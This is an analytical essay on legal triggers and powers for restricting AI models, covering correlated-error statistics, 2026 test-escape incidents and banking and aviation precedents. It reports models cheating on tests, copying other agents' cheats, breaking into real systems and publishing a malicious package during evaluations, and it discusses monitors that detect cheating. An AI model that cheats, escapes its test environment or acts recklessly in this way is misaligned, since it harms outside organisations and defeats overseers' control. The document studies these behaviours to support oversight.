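Suppose five models each show some anomaly 5% of the time, independently. The chance that all five show it together is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. An official who saw this might conclude that only a common fault could be responsible.

But all five models took the same test, which could be faulty. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in the test makes every model appear to misbehave, the anomaly will appear in all five about 1% of the time. A faulty test is then about 32,000 times as likely as coincidence to produce the shared result. Coincidence is therefore easy to rule out, but it is much harder to tell a faulty test from a real common cause.

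The models are unlikely to be independent either. A researcher can measure how far they are from independence by counting how often two of them misbehave in the same scenario. Say each misbehaves in 100 of 2,000 scenarios. Independence would put about 5 scenarios in common. If the real number is 62, and *p* is the rate for each model, the correlation is

*r* = (share of scenarios in common − *p*²) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)) = (0.031 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.6

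The effective number of independent models is then

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

which for five models is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. In other words, the average of the five is about as informative as the average of one and a half unrelated models. This is the same correction as the one for reworded questions on a benchmark, and adding models does as little good as adding rewordings. Twenty models with this correlation count as 1.6, and no number of them would count as more than 1.7.

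The table shows how this changes the chance that all five models misbehave. The calculation assumes that some scenarios provoke the anomaly more than others and that each scenario affects all five models equally (a beta-binomial model).

| Correlation between models | Effective number out of five | Chance that all five show the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.6% |
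| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.2% |

Even a weak correlation between models makes it thousands of times more likely that all of them will show the same anomaly. An authority that assumes the models are independent and multiplies their individual rates together will get many false positives.

### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Some safety-critical software systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, on the theory that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, and six never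 failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. Several students had made equivalent errors in the parts of the problem that were hard for everyone.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 of them. In one set of results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures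 were different.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they improve. They also found that a language model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. A single judge can therefore make the results for different models agree, by missing the same misbehaviour in every model that resembles it.

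Both 2025 studies relied largely on exam-style questions, and the correlation they found between models' wrong answers may not hold for cheating or deception. An authority needs to estimate the correlation for the behaviour it cares about, and to do so again for each generation of models, especially if frontier models resemble each other most.

Models can also come to share a fault by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The cheating carried over to new problems with no teammates' work in view, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of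 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

If five companies' agents work in the same online workspace and all cheat in the same way, there may be one original cheat and four copies rather than five independent cases. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during a test at the AI Security Institute, picked up and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Matched tests should therefore isolate the models from one another.

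### From an excess to a cause

Once the authority has a baseline, it can check whether the models misbehave together more often than the baseline predicts. Suppose it runs five models through 2,000 scenarios, each model misbehaves in 5% of them, and the correlation between models for comparable behaviour is 0.6. All five would be expected to misbehave together in about 34 scenarios. If they do so in 60, the excess is more than four standard errors, and the models probably share a cause beyond their known similarities.

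The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. If the true correlation is 0.8, the expected number is 63 and there is no excess. A company facing action on this evidence would be right to challenge the estimate of *r* first, so the authority should publish that estimate, along with the lowest value at which the trigger would no longer fire.

More comparisons also produce more false matches. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so checking every pair for 30 kinds of anomaly takes 5,700 comparisons. At the usual 5% error rate, about 285 of them would look significant by chance. An authority can reduce that number by naming a few anomalies in advance or by using the stricter error rates that repeated testing requires.

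The next step is to find the cause, and the first possibility to rule out is a faulty test. Suppose officials initially thought a real common cause and a faulty test were equally likely, at 1% each. If all five models misbehave, the two explanations remain equally likely. If a different team then writes a second test, with its own software and its own judge, and all five models misbehave again, the probability of a real common cause rises to about 99%. It rises only to about two-thirds if the second test reuses a component, such as the judge, that causes half of all test faults.

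The AI Security Institute's cheating study used one automated monitor to detect cheating in all five models it tested. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand, so a faulty monitor is unlikely to explain the overall result. The monitor may still have missed some cheating, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

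*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into ordinary coding tasks, so a program can tell whether an agent used one without needing a judge, but the program counts only the cheats that were built in.

If the anomaly still appears with a new test and a new judge, investigators can look at what the models themselves share. The most direct experiment would be to retrain a small model without a suspect data set, but only developers can say which data sets their models have in common.

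### Four companies in three weeks

In less than three weeks of July and August 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all gone beyond the limits of their cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, before the news about Meta and Moonshot, Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about the industry, remarked that this was "turning into something of a pattern". A trigger that required similar behaviour at three developers within a month would have fired.

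The details come from the companies' own accounts and, for Meta and Moonshot, from ComplexDiscovery:

| Developer | What the models did | How they reached the outside | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face to find test answers | Exploited an unknown software flaw | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations | A misconfiguration had left the internet open | Irregular |
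| OpenAI (second case) | Broke into a real website | A misconfiguration had left the internet open | Irregular |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness at an unnamed company | A misconfiguration had left the internet open | Irregular |
| Moonshot AI | Copied the answer key from the code-hosting site GitHub | A list of permitted sites included GitHub | Frontier Security |

Three of the four developers had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's incident arose from the problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment. In one of Anthropic's three incidents and in OpenAI's second case, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. The incidents involved four developers but only three testing environments, each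 with a different weakness.

The timing of the disclosures was also misleading. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched 141,006 test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The earliest cases it found dated from April. The disclosures therefore clustered largely because one company's announcement prompted another to search its own test runs. A trigger that counts incidents within a time window should use the date of the incident, not the date of the report.

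So far this looks like a false positive, in which faulty tests made unrelated models look alike. Anthropic at first leaned toward this explanation, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure because the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

In a longer assessment, Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It identified two faults in the models, which it called biased reasoning (explaining away signs that the internet was real) and recklessness. The worst case was Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, from which 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran the model from points partway through that episode, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were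 real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then put several of its models through the same simulated exercise, as an authority would want. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The open internet connection explains how the models got out, but not why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the others in the same position. An authority that ended its investigation on learning of the misconfiguration would therefore have missed a real fault.

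The incidents may still share a deeper cause, a tendency that developers instil when they train models by rewarding success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists cheating for reward and persistence at seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of that incident. Moonshot's model also looked for the answers instead of solving the problem, and Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean trying to finish a task even when that could do harm. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few incidents in different settings with reduced safeguards. Running all four companies' models in one sealed copy of the same environment would test it much better.

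Repairing one firm's environment did not end the problem. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026, during an evaluation involving a different company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data.

### The aviation rule

Aviation regulators have a simpler way to reason from one product to others. Under section 39.5 of the US aviation rules, the Federal Aviation Administration issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". Nobody may then operate an aircraft of that type without complying with the directive. The agency doesn't have to wait for the fault to appear a second time, because the shared design is evidence that other products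 are likely to have it or develop it.

The rule can lead to quick action. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive to all operators of the model. But the directive only told pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA had correctly treated the fault as common to the model but badly underestimated what it would take to deal with it.

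An AI law could apply the rule unchanged to products that run on the same model. If a flaw in the underlying weights makes one company's assistant leak passwords, regulators immediately have reason to suspect every other product built on those weights, without needing statistics. The rule also fits models distilled or fine-tuned from a faulty one, but the additional training may have removed the flaw, so an order to test them would make more sense than an order to withdraw them.

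The comparison with aircraft fits models from different companies less well. An aircraft's type design is a set of approved drawings on file with the regulator, but no authority has a record of which AI models share data, code or ancestors. Regulators would therefore have to infer the similarity between companies' models from test results, with all the difficulties of estimating *r*.

### A proposed early-warning system

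Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a body that would track these links. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors before 2008 mostly examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Mehta argues that AI oversight has the same gap and designs a two-layer system for the models that developers use internally.

In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators send findings to a central coordinator, which sorts them by severity and passes them to specialist groups, for example on cyberattacks or loss of control. The coordinator also watches for correlations between companies that arise through shared base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites and third-party tools, or through staff who change employers. A signal fires if, say, the same class of jailbreak works at two or more companies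 within a reporting window, or several companies cross a declared threshold for a dangerous capability in the same period.

The second layer sets how much protection each model needs, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. It uses three measures:

- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies training compute by the model's autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative red-team hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, with less credit for testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by an independent tester who can only send prompts would count as 20.
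- The alignment robustness score reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A model with high compute-at-risk or low robustness would need stronger precautions, such as tighter network isolation or more independent audits.

A two-company signal would fire very often as it stands. Suppose there are five companies, and each class of jailbreak has a 20% chance of working at each of them, independently. Each class then has a 26% chance of working at two or more. With ten classes in circulation, the chance of at least one signal is about 95%, even with no common cause. That rate would be intolerable for a trigger that restricts products. It is less of a problem here, because the signal helps the coordinator decide which reports to examine, and a false positive mainly wastes some staff time. A baseline for each class of jailbreak would still make the signal more useful.

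The first of the three measures, compute-at-risk, looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when several supposedly sealed models broke into real organisations. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so its compute-at-risk is near zero however capable it is. Mehta anticipates this and sets a small minimum for reach in the most capable models, but the break-ins suggest that the minimum should probably not be small.

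Mehta concedes that the correlation measurements do not yet exist, and that the equivalent measurements for banks took decades of regulatory reporting. Mehta suggests two US agencies as coordinators, but neither has the power to demand reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

### Patterns that nobody puts together

Lack of shared reporting is the main source of false negatives. If a fault is present in models from all five leading developers, and each developer independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least two reports is 47% and the chance of at least three is 16%. An authority that requires reports from three developers would miss this fault about five times out of six.

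The summer's incidents suggest that 30% could be too high. Anthropic found unauthorised access in only 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so an outsider who sampled 1,000 of them would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Matched tests are nearly useless for behaviour this rare, so detection depends on developers searching their own records and sharing what they find.

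METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to seeing several companies' records. It investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents. Both arrangements are voluntary. A legal trigger would require every developer to give somebody comparable access, with records in a common format.

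An authority with complete access to developers' records would still miss some patterns. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Russian influence operations were discovered through intelligence analysis, journalism and independent audits of the media, not through data from AI systems. The authority should therefore accept reports from outside the industry and match them with developers' reports.

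### Hiding in the crowd

If a pattern across companies can trigger action, each company has a reason to withhold the report that would complete the pattern. A developer may also convince itself that its case is isolated, and nobody can contradict it without seeing the others. Mehta recommends third-party audits and penalties for misreporting. Requiring developers to report from the first occurrence would also help, because they would not be the ones deciding whether a case belongs to a pattern.

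A company whose model has an embarrassing fault might also want to exaggerate how common the fault is, so it can argue that everyone else's models have it too. If the authority counts models, a developer could make the fault look widespread by testing several versions of its own model, which would probably all share it. Counting developers is better, and counting separate model lineages is better still, because two companies may have built on the same open-weight model.

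A trigger that flags outliers has a different weakness, because a developer can avoid it by making its model resemble its rivals' models. It might train on the same public safety data or imitate their outputs, which would make the models' errors more correlated. Bankers call this herding, and managers who lose money in the same way as everyone else are seldom blamed for it.

A developer could also manipulate the result by choosing which models its own is compared with. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheats in 18.6% of runs, which is unremarkable next to the open-weight models but many times the rate of OpenAI's latest models. The authority should therefore fix the comparison group in advance and not let a developer propose its own.

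A trigger based on differences between developers also needs an absolute limit. If the rate of cheating by every developer's models rose from 5% to 20% over a year, no developer would stand out, and the trigger would never fire. With an added limit of 10%, it would fire for all of them.

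## From a met trigger to an action

The drafter must choose whether a met trigger requires the authority to act or merely allows it to, who decides, what that person must prove, how much of the product the measure covers, how the developer can appeal, and how the measure ends. Banking law has the longest record on the choice between mandatory and discretionary action.

### Automatic action in US banking

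In the 1980s, US supervisors left many insolvent savings banks open in the hope that they would recover. In 1987, examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing one of them, Lincoln Savings and Loan. Five senators who had received political donations from its owner, Charles Keating, had pressed regulators on its behalf, and officials in Washington took over the case. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and the bank's failure cost taxpayers around $3 billion.

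In 1991 Congress created a regime called prompt corrective action, which ties compulsory steps to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The table shows two of the ratios it uses. A bank that misses the minimum for either one falls into the lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
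| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A recovery plan, usually within 45 days; limits on growth and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one further step, such as a forced share sale, a merger or new managers; limits on senior pay |
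| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless regulators agree that something else would work better |

In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the regime after the financial crisis. More than 300 banks had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

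GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. Bad loans and poor management come first, and capital falls only when the bank records the losses, by which time it may be too late to save the bank. GAO tested other indicators, including the quality of a bank's assets and its access to cash, and found they were important predictors of failure. It recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger. Capital was still a lagging indicator in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised but collapsed after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

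The review doesn't support a return to discretion, though. Regulators had noticed problems at many of the banks well before they failed and had the power to step in early, but they did not use it consistently.

Automatic steps also leave regulators some discretion in measuring whether the trigger is met. In May 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. That kept IndyMac in the top capital category for the quarter, but the lender failed in July.

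Like a trigger based on bank capital, one based on confirmed deaths or losses from AI would be easy to defend in court but would come late. An automatic rule needs an earlier indicator, such as a reproduced test failure, measured by someone other than the developer or a supervisor friendly to the developer.

### The case for discretion

An official with discretion can consider facts the drafter did not foresee. For example, a model might meet the threshold on a hacking test when its developer has already limited it to vetted security firms. An automatic suspension would then take a tool away from defenders and achieve little else. Discretion also makes it harder for developers to aim just below the limit. If they know that a score of 15% brings a suspension, they can aim for 14%.

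The Lincoln case illustrates the weaknesses, delay and favouritism. If outsiders can't see the criteria, they will suspect favouritism even where there is none. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a US framework that the administration had not published, so it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to the text. Companies keep the same freedom for themselves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most developers use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

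A sensible compromise is to make the mild steps automatic and leave the severe ones to officials' judgment, with a deadline. When the trigger is met, the authority must open an inquiry and order the developer to preserve its records. It must then, by a set date, either restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so.

The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, must evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI had not finished in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. If five companies each released six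 models a year, and three CAISI teams each needed six weeks per model, the teams could evaluate 25 of the 30 models in 50 working weeks, and the other five would be released without a completed evaluation. If the law instead barred release until CAISI had finished, those five would wait, possibly for months, because the government had hired too few people. Allowing the authority one short extension, only with written reasons, would limit both problems.

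### The EU's power to restrict a model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a great deal of discretion. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasoning, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

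If the Commission takes up the matter, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the provider reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

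Article 93 requires more proof for the milder of these measures than for the harsher one. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can demand a recall if it simply finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality would presumably provide some protection, since a court could strike down a recall that rested on thin evidence. But a developer can't tell from Article 93 what evidence would lead to a recall.

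The Act sets no overall deadline for getting from an alert to a measure. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model under Article 93 so far. It is only known to have asked questions, including some to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their incidents.

### Proposals for a power to stop

Since the summer of 2026, lawmakers, a state government and an AI company have all proposed new powers to block or shut down models:

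| Text | Condition for acting | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Potential for $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Blocking a release |
| Dario Amodei's outline, November | Risky training; separately, a much stronger model that is about to help build its successor | The US government | Blocking training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
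| California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, November | An emergency in which the developer refuses to act | The state | Immediate shutdown |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | "Serious and immediate danger" | The US government | Stopping the model |
| House "kill switch" bill, July | Certain emergencies | The Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown |
| UK committee report *Guardrails for growth*, November | Harms and risk thresholds still to be defined | The government, accountable to Parliament | Restricting or halting deployment |

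Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still drafting the SAFE AI Act. The table's wording for it comes from Jacobs's statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The source for the "kill switch" bill is *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). Senate negotiators also have a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

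*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on the trade blog Bureau of AI, objects that the California report and the SAFE AI outline both rely on "standards of judgment, not measurements". The objection is correct, though the flaw is more forgivable in an outline than in a statute. The bill's sponsors have asked for comments, so they have time to replace "serious and immediate danger" with events and tests that two assessors would judge the same way.

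Anthropic's draft is the only one in the table with figures for harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which relies on Politico's copy, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the company and its models, and have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Only Commerce could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

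Critics quoted in the subtitle of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) call the draft autocratic and say it lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. TechSpot remarks that 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. The thresholds are easier to meet than this suggests, because they describe the harm a model *could* cause. A model that can disable hospital networks could plausibly kill more than 50 people. The bigger problem is that a number of deaths means little without a probability. A model with a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people has the same expected number of deaths as one that is certain to kill 50, but a judge might well block only the second.

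In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline within about a day of a warning from Amazon. Anthropic published its *Policy on the AI Exponential* the same month. The framework asks for legal authority to block dangerous models and for safeguards against misuse of that power. Under the leaked draft, Commerce could not have issued the June order without a judge. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, as would any developer who faces an order with no stated evidence.

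In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further than his company's draft. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, he proposes government power to block risky training and a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. The speed limit would apply automatically if a new model is much stronger than the last. The company would have to wait before using the new model to build the next, even if nobody has found anything wrong. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to find problems, but somebody still has to define "much stronger".

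*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception for these ideas outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they apply to. The charge fits costly audits better than it fits the speed limit. A rich company can absorb the expense of audits more easily than a small rival can, but the speed limit would burden the leading laboratory at least as much as the laboratories behind it.

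California's report would give the developer the first chance to contain a system that has gone wrong, and the state could shut the system down if the company refused, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. This is valuable because a shutdown order may fail if the company has never tested the procedure. But the refusal condition needs a time limit, because a company could otherwise keep promising a fix without ever refusing.

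Two other proposals go further. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative under which a commission could delay expansions of a model's capabilities and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The developer would then have to produce evidence first, so the authority would not have to respond to a model already on the market.

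### Who decides, and on what proof

The people who test a model should not also decide whether to restrict it. Testers depend on developers for access, and a developer will be less open with someone who can shut down its product. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) separates these roles. It notes that the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, and it calls for the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable.

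Private evaluators have an additional problem, because they need clients. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the evaluators stay independent. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. That pressure would be stronger if an evaluator's report could block a client's release. California's experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment by the state would remove most of the auditors' incentive to please the companies.

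Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from political orders and need not delay action much. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side. An order issued that way expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI law could also let the authority act alone for a few days in an emergency, then require a judge's approval to keep the measure in place.

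The wording of a trigger matters more than the choice of court. Tech Times UK reports that Anthropic's draft covers only "imminent" catastrophic risks. US drug law uses a similar term, allowing the health secretary to suspend approval of a drug without a prior hearing if it poses an "imminent hazard". In 1977 Joseph Califano used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Doctors sued, but in *Forsham v. Califano* a federal court upheld the order even though the drug had been on sale since 1959, so courts can read "imminent" broadly. However, health secretaries have hardly ever used the power, and the word may be part of the reason. A drafter who wants officials to act on a danger that could materialise at any time should state that explicitly.

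### How much of the product to restrict

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

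California acted on near misses, which is easier to justify because the measure was narrow. A complete ban would probably have been a mistake. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if that figure somewhat overstates the benefit, replacing those rides with human-driven ones could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

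But the boundary only roughly matches the fault. City streets also have roadworks and police officers, so if the software misreads closures at 65 miles an hour, it may also misread them at 25. Mistakes are less dangerous at lower speeds, which is a fair reason to start with freeways. California should still check how the cars handle closures on city streets before concluding that it has contained the problem.

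In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had taken a much broader step against another driverless car company, Cruise, by suspending its driverless permits altogether. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The department cited the danger to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said they had not initially seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. A regulator that imposes a narrow restriction relies on the company to report honestly on the operations that continue, so a regulator that no longer trusts the company has a good reason to go further.

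A narrow measure also needs less evidence, because it costs less if it is unnecessary. Suppose suspending a harmless model costs $100 million, switching off one feature costs $5 million, and leaving a dangerous model alone costs $200 million. Under the cost rule for false positives and false negatives, suspension is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 33%. Switching off the feature is worthwhile above about 2% if it prevents all the harm, and above about 5% if it prevents half.

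For an AI model, the authority might switch off a single tool, restrict a capability to vetted customers, limit how long an agent can run unsupervised, or stop the developer from using the model internally. Not every authority can impose all of these measures. The Commons committee notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could therefore keep a foreign model from British customers but could not realistically shut it down. Publicly releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so any restriction has to come before release. The committee lists weak safeguards for such releases as a separate gap in UK law.

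### Appeals and release conditions

A developer can't contest a measure without seeing the evidence, so the order should include the prompts, outputs, model version and number of attempts. If publishing them would help attackers, the authority can show them to the developer in confidence. Under the EU AI Act, a provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court can order a suspension.

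Keeping the measure in force during an appeal is the right default for a dangerous model, since the company could otherwise keep selling it for months by appealing, but it is harsh when the model is harmless. Strict deadlines for the court help limit that harm, as does an expiry date after which the authority must justify renewing the measure.

The conditions for lifting an action should be as precise as the trigger for imposing it. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it set no end date but told the company how to apply for reinstatement. Prompt corrective action has a more exact rule. A parent company that guarantees a weak bank's recovery plan stays liable until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. Requiring only one good quarter would make release too easy to arrange.

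The equivalent for an AI model is a run of new tests after the fix. If the authority wants to be 95% confident that a misbehaviour now occurs in less than 1% of attempts, and allows no failures, it needs 299 attempts. A model that misbehaves exactly 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99^299). But a much better model, with a true rate of 0.1%, would still fail the test about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 attempts gives the same confidence, and the better model would fail only about 8% of the time. The extra 174 attempts are a small burden compared with a week's suspension.

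The authority should also end a measure if rival products turn out to give an attacker the same help, and examine the whole group of products instead.

### A response table

The following table puts these choices together. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Evidence | Response | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unconfirmed signal | Inquiry: the developer preserves logs and the model version, and answers questions | Automatic | After 14 days, unless someone reproduces the signal |
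| A signal that an independent team has reproduced | A narrow limit on the affected feature or group of users | Head of the authority, who must act or publish reasons within 3 days | After 30 days, or earlier if the model passes the release test or adds nothing to what other tools offer |
| Independent signals of different kinds, or confirmed grave harm | Suspension of the model | Head of the authority, with confirmation by a judge within 7 days | After 60 days unless the judge extends it, or earlier if the model passes the release test |

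The steps are based on how quickly evidence raises the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous. An unconfirmed report that is three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one raises the probability from 2% to about 6%, which justifies questions and perhaps a very light precaution. A reproduced test failure that is 18 times as likely for a dangerous model raises it from 2% to 27%, enough for a narrow limit in the example above but not for a suspension. If the regulator then finds a separate piece of evidence that is 10 times as likely for a dangerous model, such as matching logs from a real intrusion, the probability rises from 27% to 79%.

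That last calculation works only if the two signals are independent, which is why the bottom row asks for different kinds of evidence.

One further rule applies to every row. If a developer hides or falsifies evidence, the response moves up a step.

### Three invented cases

A university group reports that Alder, a coding agent, goes beyond the systems it is authorised to use in 12% of test runs, compared with 2% for the previous version. The authority opens an inquiry. Six days later, a second team using its own tasks and scoring method finds a rate of 10% for Alder and below 3% for rival agents. The authority then makes the developer cut Alder's access to anything outside the customer's own network.

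On day 15, a logistics firm finds traces of an intrusion that happened before the limit took effect, and its logs match the developer's. The firm had not heard of the university's tests. A failed test and a real intrusion are independent signals of different kinds, so the authority suspends Alder, and a judge confirms the order on day 19. The developer retrains the model. On day 50 it fails once in 473 new attempts, and the suspension ends.

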